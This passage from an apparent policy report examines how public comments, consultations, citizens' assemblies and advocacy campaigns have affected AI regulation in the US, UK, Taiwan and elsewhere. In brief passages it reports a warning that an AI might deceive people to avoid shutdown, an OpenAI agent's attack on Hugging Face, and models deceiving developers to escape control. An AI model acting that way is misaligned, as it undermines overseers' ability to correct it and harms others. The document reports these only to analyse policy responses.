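Love found that agencies often cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. He argues that agencies do this to protect a rule against lawsuits while keeping control of its content. Even when an agency changes a rule after receiving a comment, it may have had several reasons for the change.

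*DOCKET* is much larger, covering 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Its detailed results show that agencies directly adopted wording from 11% to 26% of the comments that the software had matched to a provision the agency modified or added. The introduction describes this range as how often agencies adopt commenters' wording when they rewrite provisions, which sounds like a share of the rewritten provisions. The calculation also excludes comments on provisions that stayed the same. In the files where the researchers could compare the proposal with the final rule, agencies kept 80,246 provisions as they were and modified only 12,466.

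The researchers linked about 18% of all comments to an agency reply. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Out of 1,000 comments, roughly 180 would get a reply, and agencies would agree with 45 of those and partly agree with another 20. Mass campaigns lower these figures. When the researchers grouped similar comments, agencies had answered between 27% and 87% of the groups, depending on the agency.

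When an agency said it agreed with a comment, it usually adopted the comment's wording (74% of the time, compared with 2.6% when it disagreed). Human reviewers confirmed 80% of the cases in which the software had detected borrowed wording, so the true rates are probably a little lower than those in the table.

The method misses comments that persuaded an agency to delete a provision, because a deletion adds no words to the final rule. Agencies dropped 70,279 provisions from the proposals that the researchers could compare, and some of those deletions may have been the most important effect of the comments.

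Agencies are more likely to grant small requests than large ones. According to *When Will They Listen?*, agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters asked only for clearer language, and significantly less often when they asked for a different policy. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response. Former Environmental Protection Agency officials told other researchers that they valued data and technical recommendations. A biosecurity laboratory that points out an unworkable testing deadline is therefore more likely to get a change than a thousand people who oppose the whole rule.

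None of these studies is specifically about AI. Tran and colleagues could not test influence on AI rules because many of the consultations in their collection have not produced any.

### Britain changes its mind on copyright

The British government consulted on copyright and AI from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It offered four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, let developers train on copyright works freely, or let them do so unless the owner opted out. It said it preferred the last option.

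Most respondents did not support the UK government's preferred proposal on copyright and AI. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) reports that 88% wanted licences in all cases. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 11,520 responses, most from creators, rights holders and others in the creative industries. Many repeated or adapted template letters. Officials still read every response individually, which an American research team would not have done with 10,000 short comments.

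In March 2026 the government said the opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward". It cited the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in AI and in other countries' laws. This is unusually direct evidence that a consultation mattered, since governments seldom cite public opposition when they abandon their own proposals. By giving its reasons, the government also met the IAP2 standard for consultation.

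Other pressures on the government reinforced the responses, however. Squire Patton Boggs' *UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a campaign by famous people in the creative industries. Parliament was debating a data bill at the time, and the two Houses disagreed about copyright. They compromised by requiring the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the opt-out because they thought it was stricter than the rules in competing countries, so the government's policy satisfied neither side.

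Celebrities, members of the House of Lords and large numbers of consultation respondents all opposed the policy, so nobody can say how much each group contributed to the outcome. The consultation probably made the policy harder to defend by recording the scale of the opposition. Without the bill, ministers could more easily have published a summary and carried on.

The American and British consultations overlapped in February 2025. They drew similar numbers of responses, and many people in both countries used a template to make the same complaint. The volume of comments therefore can't explain why the results differed. British respondents were opposing a specific proposal on a subject Parliament was already considering. Americans raised the complaint unprompted, in response to a plan about something else that the president could publish without a vote.

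British creators got the government to withdraw a proposal, but it did not adopt the licensing rule that 88% had supported. It said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that a reform would work. In *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to a minister dated 13 October, the committee chair Caroline Dinenage wrote that the government had still not set out what regulation it intended. A promised consultation on digital copies of people's voices and faces, due in the summer, had not started. She also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject.

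Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring AI companies to disclose the copyright works they train on. It gathered more than 10,000 signatures, but the government's reply in August 2026 offered only a review of best practice. The British consultation is evidence that a mass response can help block a change to the law, but so far it has not won a new duty. Blocking a change leaves the existing law in place, whereas a new duty requires ministers to draft it and Parliament to pass it.

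### The UN Global Dialogue

The United Nations invited written suggestions before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and received 1,534. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This was a much broader range of people than usually takes part in discussions of frontier AI.

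Few submissions discussed the dangers that most concern AI safety groups. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel of CeSIA reported that a word search found "cyber" in 518 submissions, or about a third. Only 32 discussed biological risks, 15 mentioned "superintelligence" and one mentioned "takeover".

A word search misses anyone who describes the same danger in other words. A reader checked the submissions with an AI model and found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or a similar concern. These included submissions from South Korea's AI safety institute and the African Union, which warned that an AI system might deceive people to avoid being shut down. Charbel accepted that his search had been too narrow. He then used another model to read the submissions more closely and found that about nine, still under 1%, discussed extinction or the permanent loss of human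 power. Loss of control was therefore a minority concern, though more common than the first count had suggested.

Some organisations deliberately leave specific risks out of their submissions. Charbel describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had signed his call for red lines on AI. It named no specific risk, so officials who read only that submission could not have learned what worried its signatories most. The organisations feared that officials who disagreed about one danger would dismiss the whole submission, and they hoped it would lead to further conversations. CeSIA tried to have the risks included, then declined to sign and sent its own submission.

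More than 200 submissions, about 13%, called for red lines. Charbel calls this spontaneous, although his own campaign had been promoting the phrase. Even so, more organisations seem willing to support a limit on AI than to describe the disaster it is meant to prevent.

The co-chairs' summary of the meeting emphasised other themes. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists them as unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation. The summary may reflect the submissions, but delegations from 163 countries also attended, and many of their governments had their own reasons to ask for computing power and skills.

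Charbel recommends that AI safety groups answer more consultations, because so few people raise catastrophic risks that one more submission stands out. That is plausible if officials read every response, as they did in Britain. If they summarise the most common themes, they will leave out rare concerns first. A group can improve its chances by drafting a clause that officials could use and sending it before they settle the outline. The next opportunity at the UN is the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

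## Do citizens' assemblies change AI policy?

Citizens' assemblies have had little documented effect on AI policy. The best evidence of influence comes from Taiwan, which passed a law against online scams in 2024, less than four months after 447 citizens discussed AI and the reliability of information. But the government had begun to regulate scam advertisements before the discussion. Belgium's citizens' panel met in spring 2024, after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. AI companies have run similar exercises, which led to small changes in their rules.

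Assemblies avoid one weakness of written consultations, which mostly attract people who already care about the subject. Organisers invite people at random and give them time to learn before they decide.

### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

In November 2025 two Swiss universities held an assembly on AI for the country's French-speaking region. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they recruited members by writing to 7,000 random addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend for four days.

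The volunteers differed from respondents as a whole. For example, 49% had a degree, compared with 44% of all respondents. The organisers therefore held a weighted lottery, which gave people from under-represented groups a better chance. Volunteers without a degree were about 1.6 times as likely to get a place as those with one, and graduates made up 37.5% of the final 40.

Weighting can only correct for traits that the organisers measure. About 2.5% of the people invited volunteered, and those who gave up two weekends to discuss AI were probably more interested in politics than their neighbours. The members were indeed regular voters.

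The members spent the first day learning about AI and agreeing on rules for discussion. They then chose the issues that mattered most to them and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, labels for work made by humans and help for people changing careers. Facilitators usually run the small groups at such events so that confident speakers don't dominate.

A deliberative poll is a shorter alternative. Participants hear from experts and talk in small groups, but they answer a questionnaire before and after instead of writing proposals. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, objects that this is merely an interactive survey, and that writing proposals together is much harder. But a poll can include hundreds of people, and the two questionnaires measure how far their opinions changed.

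### How Polis finds shared opinions

Polis is an online tool for finding agreement without a meeting. Participants submit short statements and vote on other people's by choosing agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to one another, which prevents arguments but also keeps them from explaining their votes. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports.

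It does this by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement, so a large group can't outvote a small one. It also makes a small correction for statements that have few votes. Suppose group A has 400 people and group B has 100. If 90% of A and 20% of B agree with a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2). A statement that 70% of each group supports has 70% support overall but scores 0.49.

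The method works well for finding compromises, but it also favours vague statements. For example, almost everyone can agree that AI should be safe, but an official can't write a law based on that.

### Taiwan's law on scam advertisements

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held a deliberative poll on how large platforms should use AI to protect the reliability of information. The ministry's *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* reports that officials sent 200,000 random text messages and received 1,760 valid replies. The 447 participants spent an afternoon in 44 online groups and questioned a panel of experts.

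Audrey Tang, then digital minister, says that more than 85% of participants were happy with a package of three policies and that the others could live with it. Tang says the package became law because of this support. Tang also says that officials asked technology companies in April whether the ideas were feasible. The legislature amended the law on electronic signatures in May and passed an anti-fraud act in July.

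The dates are consistent with this. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the cabinet brought ministries together in early April to draft the anti-fraud law. The cabinet approved the draft on 9 May, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The draft requires large platforms to help find, report and remove fraudulent advertisements, with heavy fines if they don't. In *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs dated soon after the event, Tang was already saying that participants wanted digital signatures on advertisements and more oversight of platforms.

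But Taiwan had begun regulating fraudulent advertisements earlier. Taipei Times' *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* describes rules from September 2023 that fined platforms for leaving up fake investment advertisements after a police warning. Before the law passed, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs had promised only to treat the citizens' views as "important references". In its published results, the ministry says that those views correspond to the draft law, a weaker claim than Tang's. The results list no vote on a package of three policies and no question about signed advertisements.

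The ministry's figures also show how little some opinions changed.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Fine platforms heavily when their misuse of AI damages the reliability of information | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until someone corrects them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Make platforms detect AI-generated content | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Make platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

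Ministers could have learned from an ordinary survey that heavy fines were popular. The discussion did change opinion on disclosing algorithms, where a large majority became a narrow one. The participants were also unusually well educated: about 88% had been to college, and the ministry weighted the results by age, sex and region but not by education.

Tang says that advertisements impersonating famous people fell by more than 94% within a year of the law taking effect. Official figures in the Taipei Times (2025) show a similar fall, from over 30,000 a week in May 2024 to under 1,000 about a year later, but the ministry credited its use of AI to scan for them. Both explanations could be true, because the law gave platforms a strong reason to remove what the scans found. Scammers are still trying, though, and Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July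 2026, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (*Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, 2026).

The deliberation probably made the law easier to defend and may have sped up its passage. It is unlikely to have been the main cause, since the government already wanted to stop the scams and nearly everyone agreed. The law also concerns advertising, so the case doesn't show that an assembly could win limits on frontier AI.

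### Panels with no decision to influence

Belgium held its panel while it chaired meetings of the EU's national governments. The organisers sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens’ panel on artificial intelligence* (2024). The panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss how AI should develop in Europe, its risks and opportunities, and what the EU should concentrate on for the next five years.

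The members produced nine broad messages. *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) lists first the message that AI should help workers and not replace them. The organisers had asked for "visions" instead of recommendations, hoping to inspire the EU's strategic agenda that June. Such general messages are hard to trace in later documents, and they came too late to influence the AI Act.

Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended every session, accuse the organisers in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* of using the public to make existing policy look democratic. They report that members received no briefing paper at the start, but did get a list of books and films that included *Black Mirror* and a book by the president of Microsoft. More than 40 experts contributed, mostly academics, consultants and people from business, with none from trade unions or digital rights groups. When members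 seemed too critical of AI, the organisers changed the experts for the final weekend to restore what the organisers considered balance.

This is good evidence that the organisers influenced the discussion, but weaker evidence that they determined the result, because nobody ran a second panel with different experts. A summary published by Press Club Brussels also noted a gap between the AI Act and the members' concerns, especially about deepfakes and AI's effect on the environment, so the members did not simply endorse EU policy.

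Britain's People's Panel on AI was much smaller, with 11 randomly chosen members. The campaign group Connected by Data brought them to a series of public events held alongside the Bletchley summit in 2023. They made seven recommendations, including giving citizens a central part in governing AI. Governments had published the summit's declaration before the panel finished, so the panel could not have affected the text. Universities ran the Swiss assembly without a government partner, which left officials free to ignore its proposals.

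### Exercises run by AI companies

A company can act on the public's advice without waiting for a parliament, but it can also drop the advice whenever it likes. Anthropic went further than any other company in testing what the public wanted. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, using the online platform Polis. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the results.

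Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that that model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. In 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution it used to train Claude. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and Claude. Landemore urges Anthropic to open the next revision to the public.

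OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave $100,000 each to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The survey was not a deliberation, but it had a clearer effect than the grants.

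Meta held the largest deliberations. In 2022 nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality, and two later forums on generative AI each drew more than 1,000. Landemore says they showed that deliberation can work at this scale, but she names no product that Meta changed as a result.

In these exercises, the companies chose to ask how their products should behave, which they could answer without slowing development. None of them asked whether a company should build a more powerful model.

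### Which recommendations do governments adopt?

The best general evidence comes from Spain. *Cherry-picking Participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) traced what happened to 571 proposals from local participatory processes. Proposals that were expensive or challenged existing policy were much less likely to succeed, while those with wide local support were more likely to. Well-designed processes also had more of their proposals carried out.

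A high adoption rate can therefore be misleading. If an assembly makes ten proposals and the government adopts the eight easiest, it can claim 80% adoption while rejecting the two that would have changed its policy. If an AI assembly asked for school lessons and a licence for frontier models, the government would probably adopt only the lessons.

Governments can weaken an assembly's proposals even after a strong promise to act on them, as France's climate convention shows. President Emmanuel Macron told its 150 members, chosen by lottery, that he would submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or to voters, or enact them directly as regulations. In June 2020 they presented 149 proposals for cutting emissions. Macron immediately rejected three, and ministers and legislators weakened many others. For instance, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less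 than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours, and the ban initially covered only three routes.

In early 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its response. Yet France might not have banned any flights without them. An assembly can change policy without getting most of what it asked for, so the details of a policy matter more than the number of proposals adopted.

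### Framing, cost and sample size

Organisers influence the answers by choosing the question. At an EU panel on virtual worlds in 2023, the Commission asked 150 people how to make such worlds "desirable and fair", which excluded the question of whether they were worth building. Petit and Oleart add that an improvised comedy troupe answered members' questions alongside the experts, and that on the last weekend one member was still asking what the metaverse was. Taiwan's questions were also narrow, as three of the four were about how platforms should use AI and so presupposed that it was useful.

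Organisers can reduce this problem by letting critics help choose the experts and by allowing members to call their own witnesses. But they can't remove it, as a dispute about AI safety shows. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses concern that most countries' assemblies would not discuss safety unless organisers raised it. The Swiss experience partly contradicts this. In the survey beforehand, 63% were very concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, and the members later asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions alone. But loss of control was not one of their five main issues. If an organiser briefed members on human extinction, some critics would think this corrected an omission, while others would think it steered the members towards a conclusion.

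Small samples can also miss some groups entirely. If 5% of the population belongs to a group, a random draw of 40 people has a 13% chance of including none of them (0.95⁴⁰). With 11 people the chance is 57%. Votes are less precise in small samples too. If public opinion is evenly split, the result in a random group of 40 could easily be 15 percentage points off, compared with about five points in a group the size of Taiwan's.

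Supporters reply that an assembly's value lies in the reasons its members give, and that it isn't meant to be a poll. That reply works when an assembly produces a list of arguments, but not when it produces a close vote. The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a more basic objection, which Petit and Oleart quote: "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." People outside the assembly have not heard the evidence, so they would have to trust its members blindly. Ireland dealt with this problem on abortion by following its assembly with a national debate and a referendum in 2018, but no country has done the same for AI.

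Cost is the weakest objection to citizens' assemblies. The French convention cost more than €5 million, or over €33,000 per member, which is expensive for a discussion. But technology companies spent more than twenty times as much lobbying the EU in 2023. A government would waste the money mainly if it did not intend to act on the results.

### What should an assembly decide?

Assemblies meet too slowly to handle an emergency, and most members can't diagnose a technical fault. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) recommends asking members how much risk society should accept, and later whether officials respected the answer. Members could also set limits on emergency powers in advance, such as how certain officials must be that a model is dangerous before they shut it down.

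Politicians have shown some interest in citizens' assemblies on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in its first interim report and again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent assembly in Britain. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* proposes that the United Nations include assemblies in its Global Dialogue.

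The most ambitious plan is for a global assembly on how fast frontier AI should advance. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the AI race to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay in place. Each would rather share the stag than catch a hare alone, but will chase the hare if the others seem likely to leave. Similarly, companies and governments might prefer a shared slowdown but keep racing because they don't trust each other. Landemore and Tang argue that these rivals need proof that everyone is slowing down and a witness they all trust.

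An assembly might be that witness, but technical evaluators would have to supply the proof. The comparison also holds only if the United States and China would both prefer a shared slowdown to winning. If either would rather win, better information about its rival won't persuade it to stop.

### Can AI agents stand in for citizens?

Some researchers want AI to take part on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a group. The agents could join far more discussions than a busy citizen, including technical or confidential ones.

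In the experiment, 746 Americans each helped to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three different ways, and rated their satisfaction out of 10.

| Method | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The person joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent represents the person in a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
| One AI model interviews the person and writes the policy alone | 6.1 |

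Anthis and colleagues report that representation by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the ratings in the table, representation by an agent closed a little over half of the gap. Participants considered the agents about as fair as speaking for themselves, although one felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

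The study didn't test an assembly, so it can't show that agents could replace one. Even people who took part directly were talking to machines. Participants were evenly divided when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but none of them had tried such a discussion in the study.

The agents also did not give everyone equal influence. In 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent pulled the result towards its user's views when the user told it to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those built on Anthropic's Claude. A citizen with a better model or a more aggressive prompt could therefore gain an advantage. Limits on speaking and a single model for everyone would help, but whoever chose that model would gain power over the debate. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that found the values of leading models are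 often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries.

Agents also can't learn on a citizen's behalf. People who joined the discussion themselves changed their budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The difference is small, but these were short online exercises, whereas members of an assembly have days to question experts and hear how a policy would affect someone unlike them. An agent that accurately reports a person's first opinion may misrepresent what that person would think after deliberating.

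Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to supplement human participation, not replace it. For example, agents could gather thousands of people's concerns before an assembly meets and leave its members to decide what to do about them. Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that governments are poorly prepared to supervise even this limited use. Participants in the study could read what their agents had said and object to it, but hardly anyone would check if agents spoke for millions of people at once.

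## What happened when AI bills met public pressure?

Public pressure has done more to block unpopular AI proposals than to pass strong laws. Large majorities in the United States and Britain tell pollsters they want tighter rules on AI. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025, but only after dropping the provisions that companies disliked most. The same year, the US Senate rejected a ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law, and the British government has refused to ban superintelligence despite a well-organised campaign. The AI incidents of 2026 pushed several bills forward, although most of the ideas in those bills predated the incidents.

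### What voters want, and how much they care

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt set up, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in January 2025, 87% of British adults supported making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60% wanted to outlaw AI smarter than people. More recently, Hashim and colleagues reported a poll for Transformer in which American voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

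Polls about a particular bill are much less reliable, because few people have heard of it and most respond to the pollster's description. In summer 2024, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran three polls on California's SB 1047 and found 59% to 70% support. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against.

Far fewer people think about AI unprompted. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone mentioned AI. Even in July 2026, after OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face, Luciana Berger complained to Ahmed that she had to scroll a long way through the news to find any report of it.

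By September, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) credits his resignation with bringing superintelligence to wide public attention. This is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement, but politicians seem to share it. In December, Representatives Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, each urged their party to respond to voters' worries about AI before the 2028 election.

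If Culpepper is right that business loses power as an issue becomes more prominent, companies should have found it easier to weaken the bills of 2024 and 2025 than those of late 2026.

### California and New York

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with three outside sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California. In California, a bill's sponsor is a group that proposes it and often helps write it, so the advocates' role was unusually open.

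OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, accepted several of them in August 2024. He dropped a proposed state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported the bill. Both chambers passed it by wide margins, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

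Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller one might be just as dangerous. Independent experts had raised similar doubts, so the veto doesn't prove that lobbying worked. It does show that a favourable poll has little influence when one person makes the decision. California's legislature has not overridden a governor's veto in more than forty years.

Wiener returned with a much lighter bill, SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that several state bills had shifted away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the quarrel over SB 1047. SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut a model down. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom's expert group had recommended similar measures. Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 1047.

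New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also by wide margins. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, wanted to stop developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes, while more than 150 parents wrote asking her to sign the bill as it stood. Hochul at first proposed replacing most of the text with California's. She signed the bill in December after legislative leaders agreed to amendments modeled on California's text, but with faster incident reports and a new state office to oversee developers.

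| Bill | Main duty concerning dangerous models | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, keep a shutdown capability and hire auditors | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for later violations |
| SB 53 (law) | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
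| RAISE Act as passed | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act as amended | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

In both states, the companies did best at the end of the process, when they had to persuade only a governor. Hochul's amendments cut the maximum fines by 90% and removed the one provision that could have kept a model off the market. The remaining requirements were easy for the leading companies to meet, most of which already published safety plans.

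The public's influence is harder to see. Public pressure may have made it harder for the governors to do nothing, since both eventually signed a law. Hochul signed hers about a week after President Trump threatened to sue states over their AI laws. The parents' letter may have helped preserve the 72-hour deadline, but the sponsors were also fighting for it.

### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but under the Senate's Byrd rule their provisions must mainly concern the budget. The Senate Commerce Committee tried to meet this condition by requiring states to comply with the moratorium to get federal money for broadband, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains.

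The proposed moratorium drew opposition from people who seldom work together. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, as did child safety groups, musicians, AI safety groups and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. A poll for the Institute for Family Studies found that voters opposed it by about three to one. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' rights, but abandoned it after critics called the exceptions too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

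That margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it once he no longer had the votes to keep it. Some of the most influential opponents were governors and attorneys general defending their own powers, and many others cared mainly about children or music. AI safety groups were part of the winning coalition but probably could not have won alone.

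Republican leaders tried again that autumn to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' broadband money. The order could discourage states from passing laws but could not override existing ones. Representative Ted Lieu's office made this point the next day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

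The next attempt included safety rules. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state rules on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

The trade was not obviously bad for safety. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy and technology think tank FPF, found that the draft's definition of a reportable incident was in one respect broader than the states', because it did not require anyone to have been harmed. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developers to escape their control, and it exempted developers with revenues below $50 million.

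Safety groups mostly rejected the draft's trade of federal safety rules for preemption of state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk in a statement published by ArcaMax, but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

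The sponsors responded on 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, by introducing its core as the FRONTIER Act. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, the bill would stop states from adding rules on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures but generally leave them free to regulate how people use AI. In November Trahan went further and proposed preserving any state law stronger than the federal one.

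Within eighteen months, the main proposal had gone from a ten-year ban on most state AI laws to a federal minimum that states could exceed. Criticism from safety groups probably helped, but so did the November elections, which gave Democrats control of the House and reduced Trahan's need to compromise. The concession won support from people who opposed preemption but lost the bill its leading Republican, Obernolte, who had co-written the original and has not formally joined the new version.

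### What ControlAI won in Britain

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings with British politicians, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* By then, 125 politicians had signed its statement, 93 from the Westminster Parliament and 32 from the devolved legislatures. Almost half of the politicians it met who did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the analysis, and they declare this conflict of interest.

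One comparison covers ControlAI and eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law, had won 246 parliamentary supporters in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year. ControlAI won about 94 a year, which is impressive with only about three staff working on Parliament. However, these figures count signatures rather than changes in policy, and Labour members who signed were partly endorsing their own manifesto's promise of binding rules.

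The same analysis compares ControlAI's results with a campaign that did change the law. Between 2005 and 2008, Friends of the Earth persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion. Parliament then passed the Climate Change Act. That campaign had far more public support than ControlAI's, and most people already knew about climate change.

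ControlAI was also competing with an industry that had much better access to ministers. The analysis counts at least 530 meetings where ministers discussed AI with companies and their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, more than all non-industry groups combined. The gap partly reflects ControlAI's own strategy of focusing on backbench MPs and peers.

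Its supporters went from signing it to proposing legislation in March 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate bill to prohibit superintelligence.

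Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban and seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Fewer members signed the letter than had signed ControlAI's statement, perhaps because a ban is much harder to support than a manifesto promise.

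Breese reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, justified resisting the bill by telling an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the data centres and its copyright law made training such a model illegal. A lawyer told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position. Copyright owners can sue a developer that uses their work without permission, but copyright law does not ban building a dangerous model, and a company could pay for licences and go ahead.

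The government nevertheless became more willing to regulate. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". A week later the government proposed its own AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the amendment would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish companies that did not comply. Smith objects that ministers introduced it at the last substantive stage, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

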